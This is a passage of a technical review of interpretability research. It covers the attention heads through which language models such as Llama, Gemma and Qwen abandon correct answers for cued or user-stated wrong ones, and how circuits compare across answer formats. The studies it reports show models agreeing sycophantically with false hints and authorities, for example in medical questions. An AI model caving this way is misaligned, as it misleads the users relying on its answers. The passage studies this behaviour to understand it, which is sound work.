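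The evidence for this division between readers and writers is weak. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, patching any single named reader reverses almost no flips. The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B, where patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips. When they held the writers at their values from the cued run, the same patch reversed only 1, as we would expect if readers act through writers. But patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and only 3 with the writers held fixed, so the writers also pass on the effects of other heads.

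The attention measure can also mislead. The letter B appears in the list of options as well as in the cue, and a head may attend to it because the model is about to answer B. Even without a cue, readers in two models often attended most to the letter that the cue would have named. They did so on 22 to 47% of the questions where the model chose that letter, but on only 4% of those it answered correctly. Attention to the cued letter therefore partly reflects the answer the model is about to give, and Gupta and colleagues use it only as a description and base their causal claims on interventions.

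### Are these the heads that answer ordinary questions?

Patching doesn't show what the heads do either. The replacement outputs come from a run in which the model chose the right option, so any head that carries the model's choice could restore the right answer, even if it has no special role in following cues. Gupta and colleagues say that these heads may overlap with the heads that select letters on ordinary questions, but they didn't test this.

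Other results suggest some overlap. The main writer in Llama-3.1-8B, L17 H24, has the same layer and head number as the decision head that Sun and colleagues found in its predecessor, Llama-3 8B. The strongest head in OLMo-2 7B, L18 H19, is a decision head in the same model. The BBQ tests showed that these heads also affect answers when there is no misleading text. When Gupta and colleagues set L18 H19 to its average output, caving fell from 58% to 48%, but accuracy without a cue also fell, from 100% to 83%, on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

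Sun and colleagues also traced how a misleading passage redirects the decision heads. In Llama-3 8B, they copied only L17 H24's attention weights from a run without the passage into a run with it. This raised the right option's probability by 42 percentage points, while copying the head's whole output raised it by 47. The passage therefore works mainly by changing which option the head attends to. Much of that choice depends on a single direction in the vectors at the ends of the options. Heads several layers earlier read keywords in the passage and change the values along this direction. The decision heads still had the largest effects when the passage described the wrong answer without naming it.

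In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the heads that respond to a user's opinion also retrieve ordinary answers. They patched from a plain science question into two altered versions of it. One version added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The other added no opinion but swapped the labels of the right option and a wrong one, so that the right answer became B. The model's answer changes to B in both cases.

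In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects whether or not the prompt contained an opinion (correlation 0.85). Chen and colleagues call the strongest of these "answer retrieval heads". They use "opinion heads" for the heads in earlier layers that had large effects only when the prompt contained an opinion.

The right option keeps its position when the labels change, so an early head that carries this position would look like an opinion head even if the model used it on every question. Two other results make it less likely that the opinion heads are of this kind. Probes could decode the user's answer from the opinion heads' outputs, but they couldn't decode the right answer well when there was no opinion. Ablating a few of these heads also removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions, with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B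 and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

An opinion therefore seems to enter through early heads and change the answer through later heads that the model also uses on ordinary questions. The circuit that Gupta and colleagues found may include both kinds, since its six named heads in Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 15 to 20. Decision heads still differ from Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, because they read the end of an option rather than its label.

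### Why chat format misleads

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by tuning it on conversations in chat format, where special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Gupta and colleagues compared pretrained and tuned versions of six models in both chat format and plain text. The table shows caving rates on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

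| Model | Plain text, pretrained | Plain text, tuned | Chat, pretrained | Chat, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |

In chat format, tuning appears to make the first four models much more likely to follow the hint. In plain text, this increase disappears or reverses in three of them. It remains in OLMo-2, where it is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the score is based on the model's generated text instead of the letters' logits.

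The chat comparison is misleading because the first four pretrained models answer only 11 to 16% of questions correctly in that format, even without a cue. Only a correct answer can flip, so the comparison covers just 31 to 51 questions per model. With accuracy this low, many of the correct answers may have been luck. The near-zero caving rates therefore don't show that pretrained models resist cues.

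### How little tuning it takes

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 generic examples of assistant replies, none of which contained a cue. They tested it in chat format on 400 questions where a cue had changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer. The tuned model chose the cued option on 86 to 94% of them, depending on the sample of training examples. A model tuned on 939,000 examples did so on 80%. A model tuned on 200 examples of code chose the cued option nearly as often as the one tuned on 200 assistant replies, on 81 to 91% of the questions.

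These questions tend to produce high figures because a related model had already changed its answers to them in response to hints. On questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, 200 generic examples still raised susceptibility to 0.47, the same as in the fully tuned model.

The new flips also depend largely on the heads found earlier. Patching the top eight heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54 to 73% of the flips after generic tuning and 37 to 58% after tuning on code, compared with at most 4% for random heads.

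A few lines of conversation partly produce the effect even without training. Adding eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the pretrained model's susceptibility in chat format from 0.06 to 0.14. When the same text was written as question-and-answer pairs without chat roles, susceptibility was 0.04. In a separate run with the dialogue turns, patching three readers and three writers together reversed 53% of the flips that the turns had caused. Patching the writers alone reversed 48%, and patching the readers alone reversed 2%.

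Tuning could also have changed the heads themselves. To test this, the researchers copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into a tuned model. The tuned model then chose the cued option on 81 to 82% of the test questions, compared with 80% before. Those weights don't explain why the tuned model follows the cue more often in chat format. Tuning more likely changes the input these heads receive, although it may also have changed weights that the researchers didn't copy.

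This complicates comparisons between formats. A head can seem inactive in chat format because the model can't yet answer questions in that format, even though the same head can change answers once the model has seen some dialogue.

### Swapping attention between training stages

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 publish their models after each stage of tuning. A later stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), rewards answers that a program can check. From DPO to the end of RL, susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 0.009 to 0.116. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, where RL had barely changed the weights.

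To find where this increase comes from, the researchers gave each model the attention weights that the other model, the donor, had produced on the same prompt. They did this in the six layers just below the first reader head and left everything else unchanged. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is:

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

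For example, if susceptibility is 0.40 after DPO and 0.47 after RL, and the swap raises the DPO model's susceptibility to 0.45, then $M$ is 0.05/0.07, or about 0.71. On suggested-answer cues, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions of the swap in Tulu-3 8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2 7B.

To check that these six layers were special, the researchers required in advance that swapping them move susceptibility more than twice as much as swapping any control set that excluded both them and the reader layers. Tulu-3 failed because two random sets gave values of 0.63 to 0.74. Both happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer head.

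In a second round, the researchers drew 20 new random sets for each pair of models, also avoiding the writer's layer, and all of them stayed below 0.3 in both directions. This supports the idea that the difference acts through the middle layers, but the second round isn't fully independent because they had found that layer 17 was important using the same questions. In Tulu-3, swapping layer 17 alone gave 0.64 to 0.68, nearly as much as swapping all six layers together. Changing how strongly the three reader heads attend to the cue had no such effect in that model, which is further evidence against a central role for the readers.

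### Other answers and other kinds of pressure

The heads explain much less when the model writes a free-form answer. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching the heads reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3 to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 7.1%, barely more than the best random set at 5.4%. Patching only the writers, however, reversed 17.9%.

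Chen and colleagues found more carry-over between formats, with eight of the ten strongest opinion heads on multiple-choice questions also among the ten strongest on open trivia questions. The two results are compatible, because heads can rank similarly in both formats without reversing many answers. Chen and colleagues also looked only at early heads, which may bring in the opinion in both formats while different later heads produce the answer.

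Which heads matter also depends on the kind of pressure. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming another answer, Chen and colleagues found that just four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the original right answer, apparently to suppress it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that steering against such reversals works best in a few middle-layer heads that attend strongly to expressions of doubt. Gupta and colleagues' heads still have some role here, since patching them restored 75% of the answers that Gemma-2-2b changed after a challenge and 44% of those that Llama-3.1-8B changed.

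Reducing attention to a hint makes models cave less to wrong hints, but it also makes them benefit less from correct ones. In Gemma-2-2b, multiplying the attention given to the hint by 0.1 in every layer (before the weights are rescaled to sum to one) removed 75% of the increase in caving caused by wrong hints and 76% of the accuracy gain from correct hints.

### Misleading context in medical questions

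Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, studied a similar problem in models that reason in writing before they answer. They asked each of 8,627 medical questions in five versions. One version had no cue, and the other four each added one sentence after the options. That sentence either made a clinical claim or just stated an answer, and it supported either the right option or a wrong one. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that the misleading sentences supported.

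| Model | No cue | False clinical claim | False statement of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

This agrees with Gupta and colleagues that simply stating an answer in the prompt can change the one a model gives, even in larger models that reason before answering. But the source of the cue mattered more here than in their tests. GPT-5.4 chose a false answer 71 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed it to an authority such as a clinical guideline, but only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-2b chose the cued option 71% of the time even when the user began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% without a cue.

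Despite its title, the medical study didn't locate any heads, layers or other components. It looked for mechanisms in the written reasoning of the 14-billion-parameter model. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 pieces of reasoning that ended in the cued answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each one off at various points, put the first part after the same question without the cue, and let the model finish the reasoning 30 times.

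The cued answer reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the reasoning when the cue was a false clinical claim, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare statement of the answer. Clinical claims may therefore influence the reasoning earlier, but the study didn't compare these results with reasoning from prompts without a cue, where models may also settle on an answer late. The study can't confirm or contradict the findings about attention heads, or show whether cues act through the heads that output letters on ordinary questions.

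## Does the same task in another answer format use the same components?

Few studies have compared the components a model uses to answer the same multiple-choice question in different formats, such as answering "A" and writing "flashlights and batteries", so the best evidence comes from other tasks. Researchers have mostly compared accuracy, which doesn't show which components a model uses. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), 18 open models averaged 67% on mythology questions when they chose from ten options and 26% when they wrote the answer. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) scored individual heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, both when it answered directly and when it first reasoned in writing. The two sets of scores were only weakly related (correlation 0.29 to 0.49), but this estimate is based on nine examples.

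### Word answers and letter answers

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made the closest comparison, using relations between words instead of exam questions. They gave four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models worked examples of a relation, such as opposites, and then a new word. For opposites, the model had to write the new word's opposite in the open-ended format, or find it in a list and give its letter in the multiple-choice format.

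To find the heads that matter, they mismatched the examples in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the relation. They then restored one head at a time, using its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Copying outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts identified the same heads as copying them between prompts of the same format. A year earlier, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, had ranked the heads for opposites twice, first on English open-ended prompts and then with French and multiple-choice prompts added. The two lists of the top 100 heads overlapped by 89%. This overlap is weaker evidence that the formats share heads, because the English prompts contributed to both lists.

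However, the heads' outputs differed greatly between formats. The researchers added up the outputs of the top heads to get one vector per prompt, called a function vector. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. When added to the new prompt "salty →" in Llama 3.1 70B, the vector for opposites from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts had no noticeable effect on the probability of "sweet", but it raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice format, by 53 points.

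Other heads carried the relation in a more similar form in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues found them by looking for heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same. The combined vector from these heads raised "sweet" by 49 points when it came from English open-ended prompts and by 35 when it came from multiple-choice prompts. But at most 4 of the top 20 such heads in any model were also among the 20 with the largest causal effects. Two formats can therefore depend on the same heads even though those heads pass on different information in each.

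### Judging with a rating or a verdict

Feldhus and colleagues used PEAP to study models that grade texts. They tested five models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families on five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another (entailment), how similar two sentences are, how good a chatbot's reply is, and how positive a review is. Each item appeared in two prompts, one asking for a rating from 1 to 5 and the other for a verdict, such as "Yes" or "No". Unlike the letters A to D, these verdicts have fixed meanings, so they require no symbol binding.

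The researchers traced a circuit for each format, usually keeping the 200 connections with the highest scores. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections in the rating circuit recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between good and bad texts. The researchers called the components found in both formats the "latent evaluator" and the rest "task formatters". They propose that the shared components compute how good the text is, and the format-specific ones turn the result into a number or a word.

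For Gemma-3-12B on the grammar task, the reported count is 17 heads: 3 shared by both formats, 9 used only for ratings and 5 used only for verdicts, although the detailed list has 7 verdict-only heads. The positions of these heads don't fit a simple sequence in which the model first judges and then formats its answer. The three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, while some format-specific heads are as early as layer 6. The two prompts also word their instructions differently, which might explain some of the differences in early layers.

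Which heads count as shared also changes from task to task. Four of the nine heads that are rating-only on the grammar task are at least partly shared when the same model compares sentences. Some of this variation is probably noise, because circuits traced on two halves of the same grammar data had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.35. The evidence for the three shared heads is better, because they belong to the shared part on three tasks, whether the researchers keep 50 connections or 1,000.

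### Removing the shared part

Feldhus and colleagues checked whether the shared part is specific to judging by setting its components to zero and testing the models on factual questions. As a control, they removed random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers. The table shows accuracy on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions.

| Model | Shared part | Normal | Shared part removed | Random set removed |
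|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP layers | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP layers | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP layers | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP layers | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP layers | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the shared part did less damage here than removing a random set. The researchers conclude that the shared part of these models is specialised for judging. But in the two smallest models, removing the random sets pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so almost any other set would look harmless by comparison. The evidence that judging itself collapses comes from a different intervention, which replaced the shared connections' values with values from a text that deserved the opposite judgment. Like other patches between two intact prompts, this also adds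 evidence for the wrong answer, so we can't directly compare the two kinds of damage.

Gemma-3-12B is the exception, and its three shared heads account for part of the damage. Removing only these heads lowered its accuracy on clinical knowledge from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no such effect. Without the shared heads, the model still completed factual sentences, such as one naming a capital city, as well as before, and answered yes/no and true/false questions nearly as well. The heads may therefore help the model choose among listed options, or output its choice, rather than recall facts.

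### Copying a judgment into the other format

The most direct test copies activations between formats. Feldhus and colleagues stored the shared components' outputs from a rating prompt about a text the model had rated highly, then copied them into a verdict prompt about a bad text. If the shared components carry the judgment in a form that works in both formats, the verdict should change from negative to positive. The table shows how often it did, with asterisks for results based on 26 pairs or fewer.

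| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

The transfer worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, but in 14 of the 19 results for the other models it changed at most a quarter of the verdicts. The researchers attribute the failures to the format-specific output parts. For example, they argue that transfer fails on entailment because the output part splits the probability among three verdicts. But the transfer changed nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's entailment verdicts, and it changed only 5% of Qwen2.5-14B's similarity verdicts, which are either yes or no.

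Another possibility they mention is that the shared components carry the judgment in a form that depends on the format. Their steering experiment is consistent with this. They averaged the difference in the shared components' outputs between good and bad texts, doubled it, and added it to new prompts. When both sets of prompts asked for ratings, this worked even across tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, a difference taken from the grammar task raised the average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94. Differences taken from yes/no prompts about sentence similarity never raised the similarity ratings by more than half a point, and in two models they clearly lowered them. Copying whole activations from verdict prompts into rating prompts seldom worked either. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and task, it raised fewer than 7% of low ratings to 4 or 5.

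The researchers take these failures as further evidence of separate output parts. But the failures would also occur if shared components wrote the judgment along a different direction in each format, as the heads behind function vectors seem to do.

Even the successful transfers don't fully establish what the copied activations contained. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes that a transfer should change the answer, not just its probability, and should have more effect than copying from prompts that have the same answer as the source but require a different computation. The transfers in Qwen2.5-7B meet the first condition. However, the shared part includes MLP layers that process the words of the text, so the copied activations may have carried information about the good text, from which later components computed a new judgment.

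### Instructions or examples

Formats can also differ in how they convey the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The answer is "Tokyo" in both cases, so only the description of the task changes. The study covers 17 simple tasks and 13 models, and its main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

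They looked for heads that promote words describing the task, by projecting each head's output onto the vocabulary and checking whether any of the top ten tokens was on a list of such words. A head qualified for a prompting style if this happened on at least 10% of the prompts. L16 H25, for instance, promotes "cities" with both prompting styles. On prompts that the model answered correctly, the two styles shared an average of 73% of a task's heads.

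Related tasks also share many of these heads, so overlap alone is limited evidence. The researchers therefore patched the heads' average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, didn't have the same effect. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. They were also more active when the model answered correctly, and amplifying their outputs corrected some wrong answers. A poorly worded prompt may therefore activate the usual heads too weakly rather than activate different ones.

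The result depends on how researchers select the heads. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that the heads behind function vectors were mostly different for instructions than for examples.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

De Varda and colleagues gave their 13 models the same 2,000 problems written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Each problem followed one worked example in the same format. They defined the circuit for each format as the top-scoring 1% of MLP units.

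| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Because the circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.145 means they share about a quarter of their units. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance.

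Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it wasn't statistically significant. Within 12 of the 13 models, the digit circuit contributed more to the English problems that the model got right than to those it got wrong. When the circuit contributed little, the answer was nearly always wrong, but a large contribution didn't guarantee a right answer.

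These overlaps may reflect the models' mistakes as much as the change of format. Because the scores are based on the model's own answers, a wrong answer in Italian adds the units behind that mistake to the circuit. A low overlap could mean that the model failed to do the arithmetic rather than did it differently. Consistent with this, circuits found on digit problems that the models couldn't solve didn't predict accuracy in other formats.

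### Answers that differ by a full stop

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested whether activations from prompts for one task can make a model perform that task in prompts for another. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a simple task, such as writing a word twice, followed by a new word. At layer 8 of 28, they replaced the residual stream at the example answers with averages from prompts for a different task. They then counted how often the model's answer for the new word was correct for the different task.

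Replacing the vector at a single position never worked, but replacing the vectors at all the example answers made the model write the word in capitals, instead of repeating it, 94% of the time. Most pairs of tasks gave much weaker results, and only 7 of 56 reached 50%. The researchers then tried pairs with the same operation that differed only in the form of the answer.

| Answers in the source prompt | Answers in the base prompt | Transfer |
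|---|---|---|
| CAT | CAT. | 0% |
| 5 (the length of a word) | five | 0% |
| cat cat | cat, cat | 90% |
| positive or negative | good or bad | 95–100% |

The 0% scores don't establish Cheng and Zhang's conclusion that the model represents a template for the output instead of an abstract task. When both prompts ask for capitals, the only visible sign of transfer is that the full stop disappears. A score of 0% therefore means that the copied activations failed to change the form of the answer, but it doesn't show whether the same components produce the capitals in both prompts. A better test would change both the operation and the punctuation, and check whether the model writes capitals but keeps the full stop.

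### Which stage each study measures

These results are compatible because the studies examine different stages of the computation. Yang and colleagues looked at heads that represent which task to do, and both their formats lead to the same answer, so high overlap is unsurprising. In the arithmetic study, the model also has to read number words and probably write them. The circuits can include units for this reading and writing, so they may differ between formats even if the calculation is the same. The arithmetic circuits also consist of single MLP units, whereas most of the other studies compare heads or whole layers. Two formats could use the same MLP layer but different units within it.

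Feldhus and colleagues kept the judged text the same and changed the instruction and the answer, so components that process the text can appear in both circuits while others differ. The template study tested whether activations from one prompt work in another, but did not compare lists of components. Research on function vectors shows that this transfer can fail even when the heads are the same.

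A model answering the power-failure question might therefore use the same heads to select the flashlights whether it has to output "A" or the option text, but use different heads in each format to produce the answer. It could also use some of the same heads in both formats, with those heads producing different outputs in each.

### From symbols to sentences

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether different versions of a task use the same heads by selecting heads on one version and removing them on another. Their symbolic prompts contain 200 symbols, each a B or a C. They measured how the proportion of Bs changes a model's preference between "yes" and "no", although neither answer is correct. They then searched for small sets of heads for which setting the heads to zero removed this effect and patching them from prompts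 with a different proportion reproduced it.

In the natural-language version, the model receives 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and determines whether more of them support one state than the other. Pythia-410M, a small model, answered 77% of these questions correctly. Setting eight heads to zero lowered its accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the heads were selected using such reports, 8.2 points when they were selected using the symbols, and 0.8 points when they were picked at random. Setting heads selected using the symbols to zero also lowered accuracy by 8.6 points in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

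The two versions therefore depend on some of the same heads, but these heads may only help to output "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues say their results can't distinguish this from shared processing of the evidence. They also varied the answer words while keeping the symbolic task the same. The table compares heads selected separately for each pair of answer words with heads selected for "various" and "successful" and reused for the other pairs.

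| Answer words | Effect removed by heads selected for this pair | By reused heads | Jaccard overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 81% | 77% | 0.61 |
| A / B | 86% | 70% | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 64% | 38% | 0.24 |

The sets can differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, many of the selected heads changed when only the answer words changed. The reused heads always removed far more of the effect than random heads, which removed 5 to 8%.

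## When two formats yield different components, is the model computing differently?

When new answer words change the selected heads, as in Li and colleagues' tests, the model may have used different heads, or the search may have picked a different set from several that work equally well. Two papers from 2026 suggest opposite answers. Wu and colleagues found circuits that hardly overlap and concluded that models handle different templates differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with limited overlap can substitute for each other.

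### Templates with separate circuits

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. They used CEAP, their gradient-based scoring method, to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates, then compared every pair of circuits by Jaccard overlap. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no connections between groups. The researchers also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on other tasks, and concluded that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because people can word a task in endless ways.

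Noise can't easily explain this result, because it would also separate circuits within a group. But the templates differ in grammar as well as wording. The verb has to agree with the first noun after "The teacher from the cities", but with the last noun after "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes"). Some of the difference between circuits may therefore come from this difference in grammar.

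Overlap between templates is sometimes higher than this. Wu and colleagues also tested whether small models trained on code could close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In the two ordinary models, circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.37 to 0.38 on average, so they shared just over half their connections. Random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03. Training models with most of their weights set to zero, which might have merged the circuits, didn't consistently raise the overlap.

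### Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and the first five words again. The model had to output the target. They ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, with new prompts each time. This gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

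To test whether the differences between circuits mattered, they started with the connections found in all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose there and in the other four. The transfer score is the average gain in the other four divided by the gain in the original condition. A score near 1 means the added connections help the other conditions about as much, on average, as their own, and a score near 0 means they help only their own.

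| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Control with two mechanisms | 0.79 | 0.21 | −0.06 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands have an overlap of 0.37, almost the same as the 0.39 between two circuits for the same band, so the low overlap is little evidence of specialisation. The connections found in only one condition raised accuracy by 76 points in that condition and by 73 points elsewhere. Transfer was 0.94 to 0.99 on a smaller test of verb agreement, and 0.81 to 0.99 across both tasks.

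The last row of the table comes from small transformers that the researchers trained to use two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt signalled whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, the researchers confirmed by ablation that copying depended on attention heads and that using the memorised table depended on MLP layers. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed this check. Transfer between the two rules was about −0.06, so the test can detect a real difference.

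In every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The connections found in all five recovered much less, only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Repeated searches drop different connections, so few connections are found every time, even if the model performs the same computation each time.

The result depends somewhat on the type of ablation. When the researchers used average activations instead of activations from another prompt, transfer on the copying task ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. Their tests could also miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. They did find one effect of word frequency. Measured by vocabulary projection, the models settled on rare words later, about 78 to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61 to 72% for common words. A change of labels could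 similarly delay an answer without changing the circuit, which is another possible explanation for the late switch to unusual letters in Olmo.

### Why the two results don't conflict

The copying study doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because it changed word frequency, not templates. The closest it came to a new template was a version without the ten filler words. Circuits for the versions with and without these words had an overlap of 0.54, and transfer was 0.97. That overlap is far above the near-zero values between Wu and colleagues' two groups, but removing filler words is a much smaller change than moving the noun that controls the verb.

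Testing circuits from each template on prompts from the other would help determine whether the model is computing differently. Wu and colleagues report one such test, on a single pair of prompts whose circuits had an overlap of 0.13. The table shows the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Whole model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
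| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit for the second prompt preserves most of the model's preference on the first, but the reverse test makes the model favour the wrong verb forms. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a circuit having the opposite of its intended effect. A simpler possibility is that the borrowed circuit does nothing. In this test, all connections outside the circuit carry values from the source prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form, so we would expect the model to favour that form even if the circuit had no effect. We need the score on the source prompt to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the circuit failed to transfer in this direction, but one pair of prompts can't show how often this happens.

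### How much circuits change by chance

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate, so researchers should report its uncertainty. They used exact patching, rather than a gradient approximation, to measure the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. The effect of the same connection varied widely between prompts of the same kind. Gradient methods add their own error, and because connections are selected by a cutoff, small changes in their scores can cause large changes in the circuit.

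Suppose one connection has a true average effect of 1.0 and another has 0.8, and both effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 5. If we average over 100 prompts and the two effects vary independently, the weaker connection has the higher measured average about 39% of the time. With thousands of connections near the cutoff for inclusion, two samples of prompts will give noticeably different circuits even if the model always works the same way.

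The search method can affect which components are found more than the data does. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for each Pythia model, circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG overlapped less (0.28 to 0.60) than ACDC circuits for different frequency bands did. We can therefore learn little about the effect of format by comparing two studies that also use different methods.

### Unstable scores on single questions

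Circuits can also look more different than they are, because faithfulness is unstable when the base and source prompts give similar results. Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness varied widely even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so poor averaging over prompts can't be the main cause.

Suppose the difference is 8 on one question and 0.1 on another, and the circuit falls short by 1 and 0.5 respectively. The relative errors are 0.125 and 5, which average 2.56. If we instead divide the total shortfall by the total difference, the error is 1.5/8.1, or about 0.19. Wu and colleagues recommend this pooled measure.

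Pooling, however, can let a few questions with large differences dominate the result. Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in models that grade texts. When they pooled the results for one task, five connections appeared to recover 110% of the model's behaviour. They used the median over pairs of prompts as their main measure instead.

This matters when we compare multiple-choice formats, because some formats make the model less certain. If number labels give smaller logit differences than letter labels, the circuit for numbers may have worse average faithfulness even if it misses no more of the computation than the circuit for letters. Reporting the raw shortfall as well would show whether this has happened.

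### Keeping too many connections

Some evaluation methods make circuits look more alike. Suppose a head passes information to layer 20 when the labels are letters and to layer 25 when they are numbers. If we test the letter circuit but keep all of the head's outgoing connections, we also keep the one to layer 25. The letter circuit may then work on numbers even though the search never selected that connection.

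In the copying study, when the researchers kept only the connections found in all five conditions, accuracy was 12 to 62%, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, accuracy was 51 to 99%. The increase ranged from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 points in the largest. Many studies of multiple-choice questions patch or ablate whole heads, which affects all of a head's outgoing connections. These studies can show that two formats need the same head, but not that both use the same connections from it.

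### Several circuits that fit equally well

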